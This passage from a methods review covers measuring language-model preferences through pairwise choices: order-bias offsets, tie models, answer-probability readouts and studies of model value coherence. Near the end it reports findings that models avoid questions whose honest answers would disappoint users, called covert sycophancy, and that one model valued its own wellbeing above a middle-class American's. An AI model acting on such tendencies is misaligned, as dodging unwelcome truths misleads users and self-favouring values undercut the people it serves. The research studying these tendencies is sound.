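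With a penalty on large values, the software returns an answer, but it gives every option the same score. Because each pair appears equally often in both orders, reversing the sign of every score changes neither the likelihood nor the penalty. The penalized log-likelihood has a single peak in the scores, so the peak must be where every score is zero. The equal scores come from the penalty and are not evidence that the model is indifferent. If the orders are unbalanced and the penalty also applies to b, the result can be worse, because options that came first more often get higher scores.

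Greedy decoding causes a similar problem even when order does not decide every answer. If the choices follow the additive model, the true scores and offset predict every answer correctly, and scaling them all up raises the predicted probability of those answers, so the likelihood has no maximum. In a model without an offset, contradictory answers in the two orders count as ties and keep the scores finite. Adding an offset lets the model explain those contradictions, so a prior or penalty is needed to keep the scores finite.

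### One offset or many

When offsets vary and a pair appears in only one order, the fit counts the difference between that pair's offset and the shared estimate as part of the score gap. For example, suppose order bias favours the first résumé by 2 in log-odds when both are strong, and the second by 2 when both are weak. The shared estimate could then be near zero, leaving the bias uncorrected. A weak résumé that is better than its rival by 0.5 but comes first would appear worse by 1.5. Showing the pair in both orders prevents this reversal.

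Cai and colleagues simulated offsets that varied randomly around each judge's average, while the fit assumed a single offset per judge. They measured how well the final ranking agreed with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. As the standard deviation of the offsets rose from 0 to 1, τ fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for their main method, which was still better than the same method without an offset. This result is reassuring about random variation, but less so about a bias that changes direction with quality, such as the one Yin and colleagues found.

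Fitting a separate offset for each pair, instead of one shared offset, takes a lot of data. With a gap of 1, an offset of 4 and 40 answers per order, there is about an 80% chance that all the answers in at least one order will be the same, which leaves the pair with no finite estimate of its own. A shared offset avoids most of these failures because all the pairs contribute to its estimate.

An intermediate choice is one offset per option. For 50 options, this adds 50 numbers to the fit, compared with 1 for a shared offset and 1,225 for one per pair. If the offset of a pair is the average of its two options' offsets b_i and b_j, the log-odds of choosing i in first place are

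s_i − s_j + (b_i + b_j)/2 = (s_i + b_i/2) − (s_j − b_j/2).

Each option has one score for when it appears first and another for when it appears second, and its preference score is the average of the two. This version can describe a language model that gives more weight to the quality of the first option than to that of the second, and so favours the first of two good options but the second of two bad ones. To estimate both scores, the researcher needs answers with every option in both positions.

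Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, argue for sharing a position coefficient. In their method, a language model describes how two items, such as cover letters, differ and says which is stronger on each feature it mentions. The fit gives every item a score for each feature but uses one position coefficient for all features. They report that sharing the coefficient barely affects the scores when presentation order is randomized, and that fitting a separate coefficient for each feature confirmed this. This makes sense because, under random order, an error in the coefficient raises an item's score about as often as it lowers it. Their result concerns sharing across features, however, not across pairs.

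A fit can also have separate offsets for position and label. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two political texts was, for example, more negative about an opponent. They presented each pair in four versions, with the order reversed, the labels swapped, both or neither. They could have estimated both offsets from these data, but instead corrected for the bias by averaging the four answer probabilities for each pair and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the averages.

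In their worked example, the probability of choosing one particular text varied widely:

| Place of the text | Label "1" | Label "2" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.6% | 30.1% |
| Second | 65.1% | 80.3% |

The four probabilities average 69%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1.68, or 84%, so averaging the probabilities shrinks this preference considerably. The example also shows that an additive model can fail. The estimated effects are 0.66 for first place and 1.39 for the label "1", but the log-odds also contain an interaction between place and label of size 1.79, which is larger than either effect, at least for this pair.

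Licht and colleagues found that pairwise choices ranked the texts no better overall than single ratings did when the prompt included five examples and each rating was an average of all nine grades, weighted by their probabilities. They did not try a fitted offset, so the comparison does not show how much one could have improved the pairwise scores.

### A rival model with two error rates

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, describes order bias with two error rates instead of an offset. The method assumes that one text in each pair is truly better. One rate is the probability that the model picks the worse text when the better text comes first, and the other is the probability when the better text comes second. If the model errs more often when the better text comes second, it favours the text shown first.

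Li ranks the texts by wins minus losses. With N texts and no errors, these totals would be N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. The method measures how far the actual totals depart from this sequence as N grows, then looks for the two error rates that produce the same departure in simulations. It pools the two orders before the analysis, so it can separate the rates only if one order has more answers than the other. With equal numbers, swapping the rates would give the same results.

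The two rates were generally similar across six models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and five kinds of text. This suggests little overall bias towards either position, although biases in opposite directions for different pairs could also produce similar rates.

Li reports that the method estimates a model's error rates better than a Bradley–Terry model with a bias term, but this does not establish that it ranks options better. The method also assumes that the error rates are the same for close and distant pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model with b = 1, the two rates are 12% and 50% for a gap of 1, but only 2% and 12% for a gap of 3. In Buchanan and Foster's investment choices, order decided only the closer choices, which supports rates that depend on the gap. "Error" is also hard to apply to preferences, because there is no correct answer apart from the model's own tendencies.

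### Models with a tie parameter

All of these models treat an answer as a win for one option. Rao and Kupper proposed an extension for ties in 1967, in which a judge reports a tie when the difference it perceives is below a threshold c:

P(i wins) = σ(s_i − s_j − c), P(j wins) = σ(s_j − s_i − c),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's version of 1970 gives a tie its own strength:

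P(i wins) = g_i/(g_i + g_j + ν√(g_i g_j)), P(tie) = ν√(g_i g_j)/(g_i + g_j + ν√(g_i g_j)).

A larger ν means more ties. When there is no tie, the odds between the two options are the same as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

As the gap between two options' scores grows, the predicted share of ties falls faster in Rao and Kupper's model than in Davidson's. If both models predict ties in a third of comparisons between equal options, at a gap of 2 Davidson's predicts 24% ties and Rao and Kupper's predicts 15%. Either model can also include an order offset.

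Some researchers record a tie when the model gives different answers in the two orders. If the additive model holds and each order has one independent answer, these ties follow Davidson's model exactly, with every score doubled and

ν = e^b + e^(−b).

A researcher who kept only these combined results can therefore fit Davidson's model and halve the scores to recover the preferences. The value of ν also gives the size of the order bias, though not its direction.

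### What a "no preference" answer adds and costs

Offering "no preference" as an answer changes what the tie parameter means, because the model now reports ties itself. It also tests whether order affects the model's choices only when it has no preference. If so, most of the order bias should disappear once that answer is available. A large order offset among the remaining answers would suggest that order also affects real preferences.

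However, neutral answers carry less information about the ranking. In Davidson's model, the information each answer gives about the gap between two equal options falls in proportion to the share of ties. If 90% of the answers are neutral, the researcher needs ten times as many questions for the same precision. Some of the models Mahajan and colleagues tested gave only neutral replies.

Models also differ in how often they report a tie. Among the 21 judges that Cai and colleagues kept, the share of ties ranged from 0.2% to 17.5% on Chatbot Arena and reached 24.7% on PandaLM. Each judge would therefore need its own tie parameter. The researchers left ties out of their main analysis and reached the same broad conclusions when they counted them as half wins.

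However, they warn that ties can be evidence of order bias if they are more common in one order than in the other. For example, a model might choose its preferred option when that option comes first but report a tie when it comes second. Leaving out the ties would then remove most of the evidence of order bias. The neutral answer's position and label can also affect how often the model chooses it, and fully counterbalancing three answers takes six orders instead of two.

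## Reading answer probabilities instead of letters

When a model names the first option in every trial, no fit to its letters can recover a ranking, but the probabilities behind the letters may still contain one. In the four-task example with b = 4, the poem's letter has a probability of 4.7% when the poem follows debugging and 26.9% when it follows sorting a list. Recording only the letters would usually give the poem two losses, while recording the probabilities also shows that the poem came closer to winning against sorting a list.

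### The procedure

1. Send the prompt in one presentation order and read the probability of each token that the model could write as its answer.
2. Add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same letter.
3. Divide the total for each letter by the total for both, so that the two shares add up to one.
4. Convert option i's share to log-odds.
5. Do the same in the other presentation order, again for option i, and average the two log-odds.
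6. Repeat this for the other pairs and fit the scores.

Step 2 is necessary because a model's vocabulary often contains several versions of a letter, such as "A" with and without a space in front. Suppose the plain tokens "A" and "B" have probabilities of 60% and 20%, the versions with a space in front have 5% and 10%, and other tokens have the remaining 5%. The totals are 65% for "A" and 30% for "B", which gives "A" 68% of their combined probability and log-odds of 0.77. Using only the plain tokens would give log-odds of 1.10.

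In step 5, the researcher reads the log-odds for the same option in both orders, whichever letter labels it. If joke i is labeled "A" in the first order and "B" in the second, the researcher reads the log-odds of "A" over "B" in the first and of "B" over "A" in the second.

Each prompt needs only one reading, because the reading gives the probability that repeated samples would only estimate. Comparing 50 options in two orders and four wordings takes 9,800 readings, whereas sampling ten answers per prompt would take 98,000 samples. The researcher then averages the eight log-odds for each pair.

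### Why the offset cancels

Let d be the score gap s_i − s_j. Under the additive model, the log-odds of choosing i are d + b when i comes first and d − b when it comes second. Therefore

[(d + b) + (d − b)]/2 = d, and [(d + b) − (d − b)]/2 = b.

The average gives the preference, and half the difference gives the order offset. For the tasks with b = 4, the numbers are:

| Score gap | Log-odds, listed first | Log-odds, listed second | Average | Half the difference |
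|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

Cai and colleagues prove the same identity in their comparison of averaging methods. The identity applies to each pair separately, so the offset can differ between pairs. A model might favour whichever résumé comes first by 4 when both are strong and whichever comes second by 2 when both are weak, and the averages would still be correct.

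The identity also holds if the prompt allows a neutral answer. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of a tie cancels when one option's probability is divided by the other's, so the log-odds still separate the preference from the order bias. Their experiments used written verdicts, so they did not test this on probabilities.

Averaging the two orders cancels the order effect only if swapping the options exactly reverses it. An effect that stays the same in both prompts remains in the average. The two political texts in Licht and colleagues' worked example show how large such an effect can be. In the usual layout, with the label "1" on whichever text comes first, the log-odds average 3.5, a very strong preference. With the labels swapped, they average −0.1, so a researcher who used only the usual layout would have reported a preference that nearly vanishes in the other. Averaging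 over both text orders and both labelings is safer, but it takes four prompts instead of two.

Exact probabilities also can't show whether a model that follows position is indifferent between the options. A preference combined with a position offset can produce the same two probabilities as a habit of picking the first option in a tie. The same option comes out ahead under either explanation.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

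Recording probabilities and averaging log-odds are separate decisions, and it is possible to make the first without the second. A researcher can read the probabilities and then average them directly. The next table shows the fitted scores for the four tasks with b = 4 under each method, using all six pairs:

| Readout | Average taken over | Poem | Debugging | Summary | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
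| Letters (greedy decoding) | Wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Probabilities | Log-odds | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

Averaging the probabilities avoids the ties because the average still rises with the score gap. But the scores remain compressed by the attenuation described earlier. Averaging the log-odds avoids the ties and also restores the gaps.

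The two averages differ because a large change in the odds hardly moves a probability that is already above 99%. The odds of the model choosing the poem over debugging are 148 to 1 when the poem is listed first and 1 to 20 when it is listed second. Averaging the log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of 148/20, or about 2.7 to 1. That is a probability of 73%, while averaging the two probabilities directly gives 52%.

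For a single pair, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always give the same winner, because the average probability exceeds one half and the average log-odds is positive under the same condition, p₁ > 1 − p₂. This doesn't depend on the additive model. The two methods can still produce different rankings when a fit combines several pairs, especially if some pairs are missing or the offset varies.

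If the additive model is wrong, averaging log-odds may not recover the true preference either. In Laurito and colleagues' example, the model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise chooses the model-written text 90% of the time. The model-written text then has a probability of 98% in first place and 18% in second. Averaging the log-odds gives 77%, which is closer to 90% than the 58% from averaging the probabilities, but still too low.

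### Fitting with fractional wins

The simplest fit treats each averaged log-odds as a direct measurement of the gap between two options' scores. If the data include every pair, an option's least-squares score is the sum of its gaps to all the others, divided by the total number of options. The poem's gaps to the other three options are 1, 2 and 3, so its score is (1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

The alternative is to convert each averaged log-odds back to a probability and enter it in the Bradley–Terry likelihood as a fraction of a win. The formula and the MM algorithm stay the same. Let p_ij be the probability that i beats j after averaging, and let each pair count as n_ij comparisons. Then

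W_i = Σ_j n_ij p_ij.

This total replaces the counted wins in the MM update.

If each pair counts once, the poem has 0.73 + 0.88 + 0.95 = 2.56 wins, debugging has 1.88, summarizing 1.12 and sorting 0.44. If every strength starts at 1, every denominator in the update is 3/2, so the first update gives strengths of 1.71, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.29. With the average score set to zero, further rounds converge to the true scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

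When the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, both fits give the same scores. Otherwise the results can differ, because the fits weight the pairs differently. Least squares treats the difference between log-odds of 6 and 7 as equal to the difference between 0 and 1. The likelihood fit gives a pair whose scores differ by 6 about a hundredth of the weight of an evenly matched pair. The likelihood fit is usually preferable, since a few extreme readings could dominate the scores under least squares.

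Fractional wins also prevent infinite scores. Every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every option has some fraction of a win over every other, which satisfies Ford's condition. A prior is then unnecessary and can distort the scores. If each pair counts as one comparison, Newman's prior would shrink the poem's score from 1.5 to about 0.78.

Here n_ij is a convention, so the usual standard errors are meaningless. Counting each pair as 100 comparisons instead of one would make them ten times smaller without adding any information. A bootstrap over wordings gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, because reading the probabilities directly removes sampling noise but not the variation between wordings.

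### Evidence from models used as judges

The clearest comparisons of the two readouts come from studies of language models that judge other models' answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. It compared the judge's most probable verdict with the probability-weighted average of all possible verdicts. A verdict earned one point for picking the better answer and half a point for a tie.

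The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which included separate grades, joint grades and plain choices. In the 40 cases where the judge only had to name the better answer, it was more accurate in 28. Some gains were very large. On MT-Bench, Mistral 7B scored 73.5% by its probabilities but 51.5% by its letters, which is close to what a judge would score if order decided every pair.

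The gains came from pairs on which the two orders disagreed, because combining probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't affect accuracy when both orders lead to the same verdict. In one test on RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B could also call a tie. Taking its most probable verdict in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while combining the probabilities first gave 73.1%. Many pairs that had looked like ties because the orders disagreed therefore contained a usable preference.

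A similar loss occurs when the judge grades each answer separately from 1 to 9. When the judge did not reason first, the most probable grades for the two answers tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. The probability-weighted grades picked the better answer in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

In one exception, on a difficult part of RewardBench, Mistral's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.3% when the researchers used its probabilities instead of its letters. The letters had mostly produced ties, which earned half a point each, while the probabilities showed that Mistral leaned towards the worse answer. This counts against Mistral as a judge, but not against reading probabilities in a study of preferences, where the aim is to find out which way the model leans.

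Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged probabilities rather than log-odds. For plain choices with only two possible verdicts, both averages give the same winner, so accuracy is unaffected. However, because they did not average log-odds, their results do not show whether log-odds recover the sizes of the gaps.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used answer probabilities to rank 20 chatbots. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the chatbots' answers to a large set of instructions, averaged the probabilities of the two answer tokens over both orders, and entered them as fractional wins in a Bradley–Terry fit. Kendall's τ between the resulting ranking and one based on human votes was 68.4%, compared with 66.3% when every result above one half counted as a full win. Fractional wins therefore put two more of the 190 chatbot pairs in the same order as the human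 ranking.

That is weak evidence for fractional wins, but they had little to add in this setting. Each pair of chatbots was compared on hundreds of instructions, so close and clear results averaged out even when the researchers rounded them. In a typical preference study, each pair is the same two options every time, so rounding would lose more information.

The same researchers tested how showing both orders affects non-transitive results, in which the judge's pairwise comparisons of three chatbots' answers cannot fit one ranking. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the probabilities from both orders instead of using one random order reduced these results by 17% to 44%, depending on how similar the chatbots were. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased them.

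GPT-3.5-Turbo had a very strong order bias. For over 96% of the instructions, its preference reversed in at least one of the three comparisons when the answers swapped places, and most of its probabilities were close to one half after averaging over the two orders. Xu and colleagues conclude that it could not tell good answers from bad ones. However, a large offset would also push the averaged probabilities towards one half in a judge with clear preferences.

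Their figures are consistent with this second explanation. They counted any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and found non-transitive results for 21% to 23% of the instructions. Without the tie rule, the share was 0.3% to 2.0%. Three random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, so the small differences around one half were far from random.

The four tasks with b = 4 produce the same pattern. Poem against debugging averages 52.0%, as does debugging against summarizing, so both pairs would count as ties under the rule. Poem against summarizing averages 55.8% and counts as a win. The study classifies this combination as non-transitive, although the underlying scores are consistent.

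The researchers suggest that the figure may also be low because GPT-3.5-Turbo followed some other fixed bias, such as a preference for longer answers, which would produce a consistent order too. A bias towards one label could do the same if each answer kept its label when its position changed. Averaging log-odds would have restored the sizes of the differences but could not have shown whether they reflected quality, length or labels.

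All this evidence is indirect for preferences, because the judges had a task with an accepted answer and the studies measured success by agreement with people. A direct test would fit one set of scores to the model's answer probabilities and another to the letters it chooses, then check which set better predicts its choices in new pairs or under new wordings.

### Hidden and very small probabilities

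The main obstacle is getting the answer probabilities. *GYROval* notes that commercial services rarely expose them, although both judge studies obtained them for OpenAI models. Researchers can read every logit directly with open-weight models.

A service may also return only the most probable tokens. If "B" is missing from the list, subtracting the probability of "A" from one overestimates the probability of "B", because the remainder includes every other token. In the comparison of the poem and debugging, if 0.5% of the probability went to tokens other than the two letters, subtracting the favoured letter's probability from one would give log-odds of 4.4 and −2.9 instead of 5 and −3, and the average would fall from 1 to 0.77.

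It is more honest to report a limit, since the missing letter must be less probable than the last token on the list. If that token has a probability of 0.01% and "A" has nearly 100%, the log-odds of "A" are at least 9.2. If the same option has log-odds of −3 in the other order, the average is at least 3.1. The researcher then knows which option the model prefers, but knows only the minimum size of the preference.

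Recording the limit as if it were the true value brings the order bias back. Suppose every log-odds above 4 is recorded as 4. With an offset of b = 4, the estimated gaps between the three pairs of tasks are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are half their true values but still in the right order. A pair with a true gap of 1 and an offset of 3 would have readings of 4 and −2, giving an estimated gap of 1. That is twice the estimate for a pair with the same true gap and an offset of 4.

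Rounding probabilities to two decimals has similar effects. The poem's 99.3% and 4.7% against debugging become 0.99 and 0.05, which shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.83. Its 99.9% against sorting becomes 1.00, which has infinite log-odds. Researchers should therefore save logits or log probabilities.

Very small probabilities are also hard to interpret. Log-odds of 12 and 14 both mean that the model almost never picks the other option, yet they differ by as much as log-odds of 0 and 2. A fit with fractional wins limits the influence of such readings, but only after the two orders have been averaged. A researcher can at least check whether the ranking changes when the most extreme pairs are left out.

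The measured probabilities can also vary slightly between identical calls. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how the software grouped requests, and with special software all 1,000 were identical. If grouping can change which token is most probable, it must also change the logits a little. Xu and colleagues called their judge twice in each order to reduce this noise. Repeating a sample of prompts shows how large a difference in log-odds must be to exceed it.

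### When the first token is not the answer

The readout assumes that the next token is the model's answer, but a model may begin with "Option", a formatting mark or an explanation. Suppose "A" has a probability of 1.5% as the first token and "B" has 0.5%. Dividing by their total gives "A" a share of 75%, even though the model would start with something else 98% of the time. Even a high probability for "A" can mislead, because "A" may be the first word of a reply such as "A difficult choice".

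When Wang, Zhang and Choi ran a model on their own computers without written reasoning, they supplied the beginning of the reply so that a verdict had to come next. In other cases, they looked for the place where the required answer format put the verdict. If there was none, they used the last token at which the possible verdicts together had more than half of the probability. If there was no such token either, they recorded the choice as a tie.

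In a study of preferences, that last rule would make a refusal look like indifference, so it is better to mark the answer as missing. Supplying the start of the reply also has a drawback, because it forces a choice from a model that might have declined to make one.

Researchers can check the answer probabilities on a sample of prompts by letting the model write its full reply under greedy decoding. The letter in the reply should match the letter with the higher first-token probability. If they often differ, the first-token probabilities measure something other than the model's choice.

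Another option is to compare the probabilities of the complete answers. According to *GYROval*, Shen and colleagues tried several ways of scoring ten models' answers to the World Values Survey. All the methods gave unstable results and favoured certain options, but a measure based on the probability of the whole answer was the most robust. This measure avoids relying on one letter, but it needs a correction for length because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

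### Models that reason first

Once a model has argued in writing for one option, the letter that follows is nearly certain, so the letter probabilities lose much of their information. The table shows this effect for two judges on RewardBench when they had to name the better answer. The spread is the average standard deviation of the verdict, which is 0.5 for an even split between two letters and 0 for certainty.

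| Judge | Reasons first | Spread | Accuracy from letters | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.002 | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.065 | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.215 | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.318 | 58.9% | 68.6% |

The smaller the spread, the less the probabilities add to the letters. For GPT-4o with reasoning, the gain is only 0.2 percentage points.

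When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final letter depends on the reasoning it just wrote. Suppose a model argues for the poem in 70% of its attempts and for debugging in 30%, and each time gives the matching letter a probability of 99.9%. A single attempt then gives log-odds of 6.9 or −6.9 for the poem, depending on which argument the model wrote, but its overall probability of choosing the poem is 70%, or log-odds of 0.85. To estimate the overall probability, the researcher has to sample many pieces of reasoning in each order of the options and average the final probabilities within that order before converting them to log-odds. When the letters are nearly certain, averaging their probabilities gives almost the same result as counting how often the model chooses each option.

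Turning the reasoning off makes the readout informative again, but the resulting ranking may not describe how the same model chooses when it reasons. Llama was more accurate with reasoning under both readouts, while GPT-4o was more accurate without it. Studies disagree about how reasoning affects order bias. Xu and colleagues found that it made GPT-4-Turbo's choices more consistent across the two orders. For one pair of similar chatbots, the number of instructions with a consistent choice rose from 473 to 572. The number of non-transitive results also rose, from 68 to 153. Buchanan and Foster found larger offsets with reasoning in all four of their models, and Wang, Zhang and Choi report that reasoning made severe order bias more common.

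### Substitutes when only text is available

If a service returns only text, the researcher can estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly at temperature 1. The counts from the two orders must stay separate until each set has been converted to log-odds. With few samples, all the answers in one order may be the same letter, which would make the log-odds infinite, so researchers commonly add half a count to each letter before converting.

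For a gap of 1 and b = 4, the log-odds estimate needs about 170 samples per order to be two standard errors from zero. The averaged choice rate needs only about 125 to detect the gap, because log-odds magnify the noise in a rare answer, but it does not recover the gap's size as the log-odds do. If b were known, about 77 samples per order would be enough, so estimating a shared offset from all the pairs helps when the offset is reasonably stable.

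Yin and colleagues also propose sampling as the remedy for fragile preferences. They illustrate it with two options worth 5 and 5.1 to a model that adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the first option always wins. If temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. It therefore wins 62.5% of the time across both orders, which makes the preference visible.

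They also suggest measuring the strength of a preference by its choice rate, so that an 80% preference is stronger than a 60% one. This works only if the offset is similar for both pairs, because a larger offset pulls the averaged rate closer to 50%.

When the number of samples is limited, using both orders helps more than adding repetitions. *GYROval* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 judged each pair six times. Its judgments agreed with people's 60.9% of the time when all six samples used one order, and 62.5% when three used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. *GYROval* also cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing repetitions from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.347 to 0.365. These results come from other tasks, and a model with a large offset would still need many samples after counterbalancing.

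The researcher can ask the model to state how strong its preference is instead of estimating the strength from many answers. If the model strongly prefers the poem in one order (+2) and slightly prefers debugging in the other (−1), the average of +0.5 favours the poem, whereas counting only the chosen letters would give a tie.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a version of this that uses only the written answer. The judge gave both texts a grade from 1 to 9 in the same reply, and the researchers added up the differences from the two orders. These are the accuracies on RewardBench without reasoning:

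| Judge | Names the better answer | Grades both answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 48.2% | 68.7% |

Grading both answers made all three smaller judges much more accurate and GPT-4o slightly less accurate. The smaller judges had the most room to improve, since their plain letters did little better than ties.

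When Llama chose among five strengths of preference instead of two letters, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 70.0% with reasoning and from 68.6% to 58.5% without it. The researchers used its probabilities in every case. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o came closest to the share of human votes when it chose among five strengths without reasoning, but it picked the winner most often when it chose between two letters with reasoning.

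Stated strengths are not log-odds, so averaging them may not cancel an order offset. A model may also use "strongly" for nearly every pair, just as it uses few of the numbers on a rating scale. If a service returns probabilities for some of its models, a researcher could compare the two measures on those models before relying on stated strengths for the rest.

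## What the fitted rankings say about model preferences

Fitting software returns a score for every option even when the choices were erratic, so a ranking needs three further tests before anyone treats it as a description of a model. The first is whether the scores predict choices on pairs that the researcher left out of the fit. The second is whether the ranking stays the same when the researcher asks in a different way. The third and most demanding is whether the ranking predicts what the model does when it isn't asked to choose between two options.

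A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model favours creative tasks when the prompt casts it as a comedian and practical tasks otherwise. The scores would fit the model's choices well under each wording, but the two rankings would be opposite. Another model might rank the tasks the same way under every wording and still put equal effort into all of them.

### Coherence in larger models

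Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on their 500 outcomes, and combined the answers from both presentation orders before fitting. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models chose more decisively, produced fewer cycles, and had fitted values that more accurately predicted choices left out of the fit. In the largest models, three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

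These trends overlap, since stronger preferences can by themselves make cycles rarer. In a Bradley–Terry model, if three options are spaced 1 apart in score, sampling one answer per pair produces a cycle 13% of the time. If they are spaced 3 apart, it produces a cycle 0.4% of the time, although the options have a single underlying ordering in both cases.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the larger models have value systems, partly because those models choose consistently and partly because of how they value gambles. The models compared gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes. In more capable models, the value of a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. The same was true of events without stated odds. For example, the value of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the values of individual Democratic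 candidates winning.

Another test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. Larger models valued the starting situations mostly according to the endings they were likely to lead to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the values the probes predicted explained the choices almost as well as the fitted values did.

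This is the strongest argument for treating coherence as evidence of real values, but a model that had only learned how people evaluate outcomes could pass all these tests. It would rank a chance of a prize below the prize itself, and its activations would contain information about how good an outcome is.

The paper's last test comes closer to behaviour. The researchers asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to open-ended answers, although the choices are still hypothetical.

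The abstract describes some of the values as shocking. The best-known example comes from exchange rates between human lives. For each country X, the researchers fitted a curve to the value of saving N lives,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves had equal values. By this measure, GPT-4o traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

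The logarithm makes such rates very sensitive to small errors. Suppose doubling the number of lives adds 0.2 to the value for both countries, so that a is about 0.29. A difference of only 0.66 between the curves then gives an exchange rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.2 in that difference would halve or double the rate. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports that Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates moved by a median factor of 2.47 when they changed the models' deployment context. With these curves, a shift of 0.26 in value would change the rate by that much, and it could do so without changing the ranking of the countries.

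More capable models also had more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason. If so, the rankings may describe what large models have in common better than how they differ.

### Choices that commit the model to a task

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Each model had to carry out the task it chose, and the fitted scores include a correction for order bias.

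In an experiment on tedium, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. When tedious and creative tasks involved the same amount of text, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones.

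The difference grew with capability. Its correlation with an intelligence index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that never did. The two options differ only in length, so a preference for one subject over another cannot explain the result.

The second experiment used 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 synthetic "leisure" questions. To write the leisure questions, the researchers let models generate text freely, then had a language model devise questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model ranked leisure first, followed by questions asking for an explanation of a concept or for help with a fault. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments had strongly negative scores in all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 Elo points. A 600-point gap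 is about 3.5 in log-odds, or a 97% chance of choosing the top category over the bottom one.

Each category score is based on 180 comparisons, but each question appeared in only nine, so the ranking of categories is much more reliable than the ranking of questions. Some of the leisure category's advantage may come from writing style, because its 20 questions were the only ones written by a language model, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions.

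A further analysis covered 514 questions and estimated the effect of 15 features, each with the others held constant. The table converts four of the results into the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over one at the reference level that was otherwise equally attractive:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Effect in log-odds | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
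| A very helpful answer is possible | 204 | 1.17 | 76% |
| High risk of a harmful answer | −120 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | −1.78 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | −2.67 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the aversion to unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. They think training may have taught models to avoid questions whose answers would disappoint the user. The effect is large and appears across all 20 models, but it depends on labels from 20 models whose agreement was only 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Questions with unwelcome answers may also share some feature that was not among the 15. A model that avoids such a question when it has an alternative might still answer it honestly when it has none.

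The third experiment used work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Models agreed less about job sectors, where the correlation between two models' rankings was around 0.5 to 0.6, than about question categories, where the median correlation was 0.79.

Preferences can also depend on what the model is able to do. When the researchers gave models free time to write, a language model labelled 84% of the 400 essays contemplative. When the models had free time with a web browser and a command line instead, they chose different activities. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew fractals and other mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The models' shared preference for contemplative writing is therefore a poor predictor of what each one does with tools.

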